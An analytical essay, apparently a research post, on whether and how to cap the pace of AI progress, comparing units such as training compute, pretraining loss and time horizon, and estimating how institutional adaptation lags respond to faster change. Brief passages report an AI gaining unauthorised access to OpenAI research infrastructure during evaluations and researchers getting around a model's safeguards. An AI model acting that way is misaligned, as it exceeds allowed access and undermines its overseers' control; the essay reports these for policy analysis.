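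Whether society can adjust to several models at once matters a great deal for the speed limit. Suppose two models arrive three months apart and each takes five years to absorb. If the adjustments overlap, society has adjusted to both five years and three months after the first model arrives. If it has to finish one adjustment before starting the other, it takes ten years. Nardo's argument depends on something close to the second case, in which the problem is how many models society can absorb in a given period, not how long each one takes.

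Nardo replied with a guess that ChatGPT might cause 10 percent of labour to move to other work, and GPT-4 a further 4 percent, and argued that this would do less harm spread over five to ten years than over three months. This argument is better than the original one because it allows for overlap and still explains why speed could hurt. But it requires a different measurement, the share of the workforce that can move each year. If employees change jobs every five to ten years, as Nardo assumed, then 10 to 20 percent change jobs each year, and moving 14 percent would take between about eight and 17 months of ordinary job changes. The real time is surely longer, since many people who change jobs stay in the same occupation, but Nardo's numbers don't obviously support a period of five to ten years.

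Some commenters doubted that more time would help. Workers who lost farming jobs had moved into manufacturing and later into services, but one commenter could not see where workers would go once AI automated services too. Nardo answered that voters could choose to redistribute wealth if change was slow enough for elections to correct mistakes. Another reader objected that democracy might not last if AI made most people economically and militarily irrelevant. In that case, a slower pace would only delay the damage.

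### Spare computing power and a different unit

Under the first post, a commenter warned that a cap growing no faster than the hardware would leave a large, permanent compute overhang, making it easy for someone to rush ahead. Another replied that Nardo's cap would double every 18 months, while under Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, and the first commenter accepted this. A third preferred to tolerate an overhang, because stopping cheats might be easier than solving alignment in a hurry.

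The comparison with Moore's law still holds, but barely. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, slightly slower than the cap. But companies have also been spending more, and the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. That is 0.40 OOMs a year, twice the rate of the cap. If that continued under Nardo's limit, the ratio of computing power sold to the training compute allowed would grow tenfold every five years.

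Existing data centers can already train models with far more compute than the cap would allow. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) found that a single site could complete that many runs in a month. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, the same site could complete a run at Nardo's 2026 cap in under 11 hours. Companies might have built less computing capacity if the cap had been in force, but they would still have needed many chips to serve their customers.

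Another commenter suggested limiting the yearly improvement on a basket of benchmarks, which would also cover progress from better algorithms and fine-tuning. Nardo liked the idea and compared it to the way economists measure inflation. Nardo guessed that the best rule would limit computation directly and use the basket to adjust the limit. The commenter later noticed that developers could get around a limit based on the basket by moving into fields it did not cover, and proposed limiting new, specialised models to what general language models could do in those fields.

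Later events support the case for measuring more than the size of the final training run. OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks the total was probably higher when the experiments leading up to GPT-5 are included. A cap on raw training computation would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. Nardo's footprint might have captured the improvement, but only if someone could estimate how much more efficient OpenAI's methods had become.

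### The cap and the models of 2026

The largest training run on Epoch AI's public record is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 79 times the cap for 2026. The table applies Nardo's formula to Epoch AI's estimates without correcting for better algorithms. Correcting for them would make the excess larger and the dates later.

| Model | Estimated operations | Multiple of the 2026 cap | Allowed from |
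|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 | August 2028 |
| Claude Opus 4 (speculative) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 24 | November 2032 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 73 | April 2035 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 79 | June 2035 |

The newest models are probably further over the cap. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Training compute has also grown faster than Nardo assumed. Epoch AI now estimates its growth at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year since 2020, three and a half times the target.

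Some people have taken up new models within months, which is evidence against Nardo's claim that faster progress brings no benefit because the economy takes years to adapt to a better model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 4 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in April 2026 and 25 percent in August. In 6 percent of the August papers, the mathematicians credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Greater willingness to mention AI may explain some of the increase, but is unlikely to explain all of a sixfold rise in four months. Under the cap, these mathematicians would have had nothing as capable as GPT-4.

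So the strong version of Nardo's second step is wrong, at least for research. A weaker version could still be true, in which most of the economy gains less from each new model because it is still adjusting to the last one. Figures on how many people use AI cannot settle this, because people can use AI heavily without their employers producing more. A proper test would compare the productivity of firms that had time to reorganise around one model with that of firms that kept switching to the latest.

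There is less evidence on Nardo's third step, the harms of going too fast. Polls that Epoch AI ran with Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents after Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model. Three months is a short time to look for damage that may build up slowly, and the polls covered only one kind of harm.

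## Choosing a unit in which AI progress and institutional change can be compared

Two people who agree on how long each institution takes to adapt could still calculate incompatible limits on the rate of AI progress if one measures progress by training compute and the other by the amount of work people hand over to AI. The tolerated deficit and the tolerable rate must therefore be expressed in the same unit.

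A good unit would pass four tests. Regulators could measure it before a model is in use, and ideally before a company has trained it. Companies could control it, so that they know how to stay within a limit. They could not easily lower the number while capability keeps rising. And each further unit would require roughly the same adjustment from institutions as the last. The formula needs this fourth property because it treats every doubling as equal. If later doublings are harder to absorb than earlier ones, institutions fall further behind even though AI stays within the limit.

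### Compute, with and without better algorithms

Training compute does best on the first two tests. A company knows how large a training run will be before it starts, and can choose a smaller one. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs have grown by 0.7 OOMs a year since 2020, which is fivefold growth each year. But companies can get around a cap by using compute in ways the cap does not cover, such as running experiments or letting a finished model think for longer. The same amount of compute also produces a better model each year, so equal increases in compute do not mean equal changes for institutions.

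Effective compute corrects for that. Epoch AI defines it as training compute multiplied by the *compute efficiency gain*, the factor by which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of this gain, which range from roughly threefold to fourfold a year. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of about 15 to 20 a year, or 1.2 to 1.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

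The efficiency gain is much harder to measure than the computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the publicly known methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or only about 1.9 times a year. Gains may well be larger in bigger models. After five years, a gain of 1.9 times a year and a gain of four times a year differ about fortyfold, so a cap on effective compute would depend heavily on whose estimate the regulator used. Companies also have a reason to understate the gain, and they can hide an improved dataset more easily than a data center.

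### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed *pretraining loss* as a unit that reflects better algorithms without anyone having to estimate them. Language models learn to predict text during *pretraining*, the first stage of their training, and the loss measures how badly they predict text they have not seen, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same thing as, roughly, the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by this measure and use it in shared safety standards. Under the plan, as described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross a limit only once its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had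 reached a set milestone.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect the effects of the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

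Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI's data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Scores also depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into pieces, which makes companies hard to compare.

The newest rate comes from METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which looked at 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year, then by about 14 percent. Nobody knows how much a legislature would have to adapt to a further 14 percent fall.

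### Time horizon and composite indices

A time horizon is easier to connect to institutions, since employers and regulators can picture a task that takes a person a day. The seven-month doubling time used earlier covers 2019 to 2025. For recent models, *METR Time Horizons* gives about 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. At these speeds, an institution that can tolerate being three doublings behind has to adjust within 10 to 12 months, compared with 21 months at the earlier rate.

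Estimates of the time horizon's growth rate are more reliable than estimates of the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This favours a rule that limits how fast the horizon doubles over one that forbids, say, models with a horizon above 100 hours.

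Equal multiples of the horizon are not equally difficult for AI, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Equal multiples may also affect institutions differently. An employer may not reorganise anything when AI progresses from one-second to eight-second tasks, but may well do so when it progresses from one-hour to eight-hour tasks.

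The choice of tasks matters too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covers capabilities that bear on AI research. According to Newsroom America, the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

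Composite indices combine many benchmarks into one score, which makes it harder for a company to look good or bad by concentrating on one of them. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) uses a trend of 29 points a year for the AECI. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that progress on the AECI had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

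An index point has no meaning outside the index, though, and the trend depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on a fourth, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Whoever chose the benchmarks for a pacing rule would therefore influence how fast the rule allowed AI to progress.

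### Automation, use and revenue

The share of tasks that AI performs comes closest to what labour markets have to absorb, but it is hard to measure. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Narayanan, Cotra discusses a proposal to track the percentage of live issues on the software platform GitHub that AI resolves. Once AI can handle one kind of issue, people use it for all issues of that kind, and only the issues it cannot handle remain. The measured share could therefore stay flat while AI took over more and more of the original work. A fixed list of tasks avoids this problem but goes out of date, and the growth rate depends entirely on which tasks are listed.

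Figures for use and revenue are available only after the changes they measure. They can also change very fast, as with the sixfold rise in the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI. Revenue depends on both use and price, so a company that halves its price and doubles its sales reports no revenue growth. Governments could restrict use by restricting releases, but a limit on revenue would mostly encourage companies to give their products away.

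| Unit | Newest growth rate | Known in advance | Controllable | Hard to game | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 times a year | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Effective compute | 15–20 times a year | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Pretraining loss | Down 0.156 a year at OpenAI | During training | Mostly | No | Unknown |
| Time horizon | Doubles every 3.5–4 months | After training | Indirectly | Partly | Partly |
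| Composite index | About 29 points a year (AECI) | After training | Indirectly | Partly | Unknown |
| Share of tasks automated | Depends on the list | No | Barely | No | Closest |
| Use or revenue | Maths preprints acknowledging AI: 4% to 25% in four months | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

No unit passes all four tests. The units that companies can control most directly are the least informative about what institutions face. The most workable approach is probably to state the deficit and the tolerable rate in terms of time horizon, then convert the rate into a limit on compute.

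### Converting a time horizon into compute

Changing a doubling time into orders of magnitude only takes arithmetic:

OOMs a year = 3.6 ÷ doubling time in months

A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 0.52 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. If institutions lag by five years and can tolerate a deficit of three doublings, the limit is one doubling every 20 months, or 0.18 OOMs a year. Converting time horizon into compute requires a theory of how compute produces longer time horizons.

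Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide one. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, and that the limiting resource for experiments is computing power, not researchers. Once things settle down, algorithmic efficiency then grows in proportion to experimental compute. With all growth rates in OOMs a year, the model becomes

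horizon growth = γ × (training compute growth + efficiency growth)

efficiency growth = k × experimental compute growth

Here γ is the number of OOMs that the horizon gains from one OOM of effective compute, and k measures how strongly experiments improve algorithms. If a company divides its research computing between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, and

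horizon growth = γ × (1 + k) × compute growth

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates. The researchers infer from this that γ is constant, which makes horizon growth proportional to compute growth. If so, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the horizon, lengthening a doubling time of seven months to 14.

A constant γ should also show up among models that share the same algorithms and differ only in size. Whitfill and colleagues compared models within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, mostly estimating their time horizons from other benchmarks. On logarithmic scales, the relationship was nearly a straight line over about four OOMs of training compute, and a single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the remaining variation. The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained all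 sizes of Llama on the same amount of text, which gave the smaller models far more text for their size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95 percent. Whitfill and colleagues do not regard two families as decisive, and because the test concerns only γ, it does not show that computing power is what limits algorithmic research.

Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model projects that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, AI would reach that horizon seven years later than the trend implies.

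OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so one OOM of compute went with about one OOM of horizon. At that ratio, limiting the horizon to one doubling every 20 months allows compute to grow by 0.18 OOMs, or 52 percent, a year. This is close to Nardo's target of 0.2, though Nardo did not derive it this way. If horizons now double every 3.5 months while compute grows as before, each OOM of compute brings two OOMs of horizon, and the limit on compute growth falls to 0.09 OOMs, or 23 percent, a year.

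The limit would have to cover experiments as well as the final training run. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5 times a year, or 0.54 OOMs. Combined with 0.52 OOMs of compute growth, that puts γ at about 0.5. If a government froze the size of training runs but let experimental compute grow as before, the horizon would still grow by 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.27 OOMs a year. It would double about every 13 months, which is faster than a 20-month target allows.

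### When the exchange rate changes

The sevenfold acceleration in the decline of loss at OpenAI makes any such conversion less reliable. Standard scaling laws predict that loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows steadily, because each further improvement requires a larger multiple of compute. Instead, loss suddenly fell faster. If better methods caused this, a fixed amount of compute now produces a stronger model than the old data imply, so a limit on compute has become looser without anyone changing it.

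AI itself could produce the better methods. Whitfill and colleagues exclude a runaway process in which AI research labour drives progress without more computing power, and say that their model holds only until one begins. In the example with frozen training runs, if the pace of algorithmic progress doubled, the time horizon would again double about every seven months, and a compute limit would have failed completely even if every company obeyed it.

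*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and may then have solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary research all at once and exploited a compute overhang in several quick steps. A limit on compute would have applied to those steps, but not to the accumulated research. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

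Capability did not visibly accelerate sevenfold either. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the acceleration in loss at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, so benchmark scores can rise while loss hardly changes. Anthropic's loss has apparently fallen faster in 2026 too, but the change is less clear.

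Tightening a compute limit sevenfold on this evidence would therefore be a mistake, and so would setting the limit once from data that end in 2025. Regulators would have to re-estimate the exchange rate from new models, and the old limit may be too loose while they do so.

### Whether institutions face capabilities or products

All of this assumes that institutions must adapt to what AI can do. One could object that they only have to adapt to what people do with it. Courts decide the cases that people bring, and workers lose their jobs when employers reorganise, not when a model gets a higher benchmark score.

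Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, defended a version of this view in the conversation with Cotra, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the broader position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan argued that AI systems often have to learn from their mistakes inside real organisations, which takes time, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences and people do not want to be experimented on. The effects on everyone outside AI companies would therefore be gradual, whatever happened inside them.

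Cotra replied that the two of them were asking different questions. AI may well take a long time to replace the last job, because the most cautious professions will resist it. But the first explosive consequences could come much earlier, especially from harmful uses, which regulation and customer preferences do not restrain in the same way. Cotra worried most that companies would use AI almost exclusively to develop better AI, so the public would notice little until very capable systems arrived within a few years.

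Much of the disagreement is about whether skills learned in simulations and inside AI companies transfer to messy work elsewhere. If they do, the slow gathering of experience that Narayanan's argument relies on matters much less. Narayanan accepted this, and said his assessment would change substantially if he saw companies hand broad decisions to AI internally.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still hold that the speed of human and organisational change limits social transformation more than progress in capabilities does. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but would rather reform the institutions that cause the delay. They also see a widening gap between AI's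 performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

If they are right, a deficit measured in time horizon overstates what most courts and employers currently have to cope with. But measuring only deployment is circular, because adoption is slow partly because institutions are slow. A hospital that could not work out how to use AI safely would make progress look slow, and the rule would then allow capabilities to grow faster. Unused capability would accumulate, much as spare computing power does in an overhang. A successful reform of clinical trials, which Kapoor and colleagues want, could bring years of that unused capability into use at once.

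Some capabilities also matter before any customer can use them, because AI companies already use their models to speed up their own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

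The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is also open to dispute. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress on the ECI doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were not yet good enough to explain the change. Anthropic's progress could have sped up for the same reason a year later. That would weaken the case that AI is speeding up research, though Anthropic's capabilities would still have advanced twice as fast as before.

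Cyberattacks do not depend on wide adoption either. dprkay links to an incident on 19 July 2026 in which an AI gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's research infrastructure during evaluations called ExploitGym. Outside the laboratory, a single attacker with access to a capable model is enough for an attack. Narayanan answers that defenders can automate their work too. That may be true, but they have to be ready when the first attacker gains the capability.

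The unit should depend on the institution. Security teams and the regulators who oversee AI development need to start adapting when a capability first exists, so time horizon or a specialised test is the better measure for them. For courts and labour markets, the amount of AI use better reflects the burden they face now, while capability indicates how much that burden could grow if adoption sped up.

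## Whether lags observed under slow change hold under fast change

Suppose a legislature took five years to adjust to a technology whose capability doubled every 30 months. AI's time horizon now doubles about every four months. The legislature might respond sooner to faster change, because the news is more alarming and voters complain more. It might instead take longer, because its committees have more to deal with and each bill goes out of date before the final vote. Five years could therefore be too long or too short an estimate of the lag for AI, and dividing the tolerated deficit by it would give the wrong speed limit either way.

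The correction depends on how responsive the lag is to the speed of change, which nobody seems to have measured directly for legislatures, courts or labour markets. Indirect evidence comes from the spread of older technologies, Covid vaccines and the US government's dealings with AI companies in June 2026.

### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into the same problem in the 1970s. Past data showed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, a relationship called the Phillips curve, so it seemed that a central bank could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the data came from a time when the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped trying, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the curve shifted. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas drew the general lesson,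 now called the *Lucas critique*, that a regularity in past data may not survive a change of policy, because people change the behaviour that produced it. Economists should instead model the things that stay the same, such as what people want and what resources they have.

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the critique against extrapolating Moore's law. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had charted computing power growing at its historical rate even after $1,000 would buy a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky objected that chips improve only as fast as engineers can design them, and that if the engineers were software running on those chips, each doubling would make the next one faster. In the most naive version, the doublings take 18 months, then nine, then four and a half, and computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky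 didn't believe that figure, only that progress would be faster than the old trend.

The economist Robin Hanson preferred to forecast from the record of similar cases, which psychologists call the outside view. Hanson argued that people who reason from the details of their own case make errors that accumulate, and can always find a reason why their case is exceptional. He also distrusted theoretical quantities that nobody had tested on familiar cases.

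Hanson's warning applies to anyone who assumes that institutions will speed up because AI is important. A measured lag at least has evidence behind it. But the speed of change matters here because a pacing rule would control it, so anyone setting the rule has to know how the lag varies with speed. The rule would also be a change of policy in Lucas's sense. A legislature that knows AI will improve slowly has less reason to hurry, so a slower pace could lengthen the very lags used to justify it.

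### How responsiveness changes the speed limit

A simple model needs one new number, β, for the responsiveness of the lag:

lag = L₀ × (v₀ ÷ v)^β

Here L₀ is the historical lag, v₀ is the speed of change at that time, and v is the new speed. If β is 0, the lag never changes. If β is 0.5, a fourfold increase in speed halves the lag. A negative β means that the institution gets slower under pressure. The steady deficit is the speed multiplied by the lag, which gives

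steady deficit = v₀ × L₀ × (v ÷ v₀)^(1 − β)

When β is below 1, the deficit grows with speed. At exactly 1 it stays constant, and above 1 it shrinks.

In the example, the legislature's lag was five years when the technology progressed at 0.4 doublings a year, so its deficit was two doublings. The table shows what happens if progress becomes four times as fast, or one doubling every 7.5 months. The last column gives the fastest pace that keeps the deficit within three doublings.

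| β | New lag | New deficit | Fastest tolerable pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10 years | 16 doublings | One doubling every 23 months |
| 0 | 5 years | 8 doublings | One doubling every 20 months |
| 0.5 | 2.5 years | 4 doublings | One doubling every 13 months |
| 1 | 15 months | 2 doublings | No limit |
| 1.5 | 7.5 months | 1 doubling | No limit |

For β = 0.5, the limit is 0.4 × (3 ÷ 2)² = 0.9 doublings a year. For other values of β below 1, the exponent is 1 ÷ (1 − β).

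With β = 1, the legislature is two doublings behind at any speed, so slowing AI down wouldn't help someone who can accept only one doubling, and someone who can accept three has no reason to do it. With β = 1.5, the legislature keeps up better the faster AI improves, and would fall more than three doublings behind only if progress slowed to less than about one doubling every 67 months. Real institutions are unlikely to behave like that over a wide range of speeds, because hearings and votes take some minimum time. Once the lag reaches its minimum, there is a speed limit again. If the legislature can never adjust in less than six months, the limit for someone who can accept three doublings is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 doublings a year, however responsive the legislature was at slower speeds.

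As β approaches 1, small differences in it greatly change the rate of progress the legislature could tolerate. At 0.8 it could tolerate a doubling every four months, and at 0.9 one every 16 days. If regulators assumed 0.8 and the true value was 0.5, the deficit would reach 5.5 doublings instead of three. If they assumed 0.5 and the true value was 0.8, the deficit would stay within the limit, at about 2.4 doublings, but AI would progress less than a third as fast as it could.

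Responsiveness also weakens the case for slowing down. With a fixed lag, cutting the pace to a quarter also cuts the deficit to a quarter. With β = 0.5, the same slowdown only halves the deficit, because the legislature takes twice as long.

### Two centuries of adoption lags

Countries have been taking up new technologies increasingly quickly. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries after their invention. The average lag was 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. Newer technologies arrived sooner, a trend that began long before computers.

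*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the analysis to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 117 years for mechanical spindles, invented in 1779, but 51 years for the telephone, 14 for personal computers and six for the internet. Worldwide, the lag fell by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention, a rate that halves it every 62 years. In advanced economies it fell by about 0.7 percent, which halves it every 102 years.

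Calculating β from this also requires knowing how much the pace of technological change increased, which neither study measures. If the pace doubled every century, the figure for advanced economies implies a β of about 1. If it quadrupled, β is about 0.5. If it did not rise at all, lags must have fallen for other reasons, such as cheaper transport and richer customers, and the data contain no information about β.

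Since 1990 the decline looks much steeper, at 5.7 percent a year. I don't put much weight on this figure, because it rests on three generations of mobile phone network.

A technology invented in 2009 cannot have a 40-year lag yet, so countries that will take that long to adopt it are missing from the data. Other recent technologies spread slowly, with average lags of 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars.

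These are also lags in adoption, which is only the start of adaptation. Fink and colleagues distinguish when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country then uses it. For technologies invented a century apart, the arrival lag fell by 67 percent, while intensity of use relative to advanced economies rose by only 12 percent. Courts and regulators have to adapt to adoption itself, so faster adoption leaves them less time and does not show that they have become quicker.

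### Covid vaccines

Vaccine authorization is the clearest case of an institution speeding up. Lythgoe and Middleton (2021), in *Comparison of COVID-19 Vaccine Approvals at the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that the FDA took a median of 21 days to review three Covid vaccines. Its median for the 21 new vaccines it approved between 2010 and 2020 was 12 months, about 17 times as long.

Testing of drugs and vaccines also sped up during Covid. In *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, de Jong, Hermans and colleagues (2024) studied 81 drugs and vaccines that the European Medicines Agency authorized between 2012 and 2022. The median time from the first human trial to authorization was 7.3 years, compared with 1.3 years for Covid products. Companies ran trial phases in parallel, regulators examined results as they came in, and governments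 provided enormous sums at once. After adjusting for other factors, an outbreak was associated with 5.4 years' less development time (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 8.2). But products for Ebola, also an emergency, took 5.5 years.

The FDA reviewed vaccines faster mainly because of the emergency, not because more vaccines were arriving, so a β calculated from its figures is misleading. The agency went from approving about two vaccines a year to authorizing three in 99 days, a rate nearly six times as high, while its review time fell 17-fold. Those figures give a β of about 1.6, which would mean that no speed limit was necessary.

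The two review times also measure different things. The 21-day figure is the time to an emergency authorization, and regulators acknowledged that they needed more data for full approval. How long people wait also depends on when companies apply. Canada's regulator took a median of 84 days, but Canadians waited hardly any longer because companies had applied there an average of 65 days earlier.

de Jong and colleagues say that nobody could routinely repeat the Covid and Ebola efforts because they overburdened trial staff and regulators, though neither study counted how much other work fell behind. The high β may therefore hold for one emergency but not for a new one every few months, which is closer to what fast AI progress would bring.

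Without an emergency, review times need not fall. *Regulatory Review Time of Vaccine Approvals in China Between 2005 and 2024* reports that China's median review time was six months longer than the American median, and that China's review times fluctuated over the two decades but remained long.

### The US government in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of such models. Anthropic released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed export controls on both three days later, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Axios' *Trump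 administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request and had clearance for a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, although the June order disclaimed any licensing requirement and Congress had not explicitly authorized one.

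A government that can withdraw a model within three days of its release is not tied to a five-year lag. But it had not finished adapting. It completed the testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still secret. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. In November the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. So the first response took days or weeks, but seven months after the Mythos announcement companies still had no public rule to follow.

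The agencies behind the response were also short of capacity. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the government had cut the staff of its main civilian cybersecurity agency by a third, and that the order did not explain how the agency would staff the tests. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for testing, but Trump rejected it over fears for innovation, and the final order allowed 30. The shorter deadline reduces the official lag without enabling anyone to test a model three times as fast.

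Speed may have made the decision worse. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the controls removed a model from the market over an ability that was already widely available. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an older example from the Cuban missile crisis. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. β measures only how long an institution takes to respond, so a bad decision made in a hurry counts as successful adaptation.

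### Which way the error probably runs

A speed limit based on a historical lag will be too strict if institutions would adapt faster than that under fast change, and too loose if they would adapt more slowly. The direction of the error probably differs between institutions, and most of the entries below are judgements rather than measurements.

| Institution | Historical lag is probably | Evidence on β |
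|---|---|---|
| Agencies with emergency powers, first response | Too long | Covid vaccines and June 2026 |
| The same agencies, permanent rules | About right | Weak |
| Legislatures | Somewhat too long | Not measured |
| Courts | Too short | Not measured |
| Labour markets | Too short | Not measured |
| AI companies' security teams | Too long | One case |
| Security teams at hospitals and utilities | Unclear | Not measured |

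Legislatures can pass emergency laws quickly, but elections and sessions follow a calendar. Appeals judges cannot rule until the lower court has decided, and a surge of new disputes lengthens the wait for everyone. Workers who lose their jobs at the same time compete for the same vacancies and training places. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people do not think or learn faster when technology advances faster. It compares tenfold acceleration to a century of normal change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but human decisions and institutional schedules would still cause delays.

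Security teams at AI companies have more room to speed up. Within the 18 days of the export controls, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. In the month before launch, the company had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams, which it could not repeat with every new model.

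A β between 0 and 0.5 seems a reasonable starting assumption for completed adaptation, because almost all the evidence for higher values comes from initial responses to emergencies. To get a better estimate, researchers would have to follow the same institution through several comparable changes at different speeds, measure how long it took each time to get a permanent rule working, and count the other work that staff postponed in the meantime.

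## Whether adaptation times add up or run side by side

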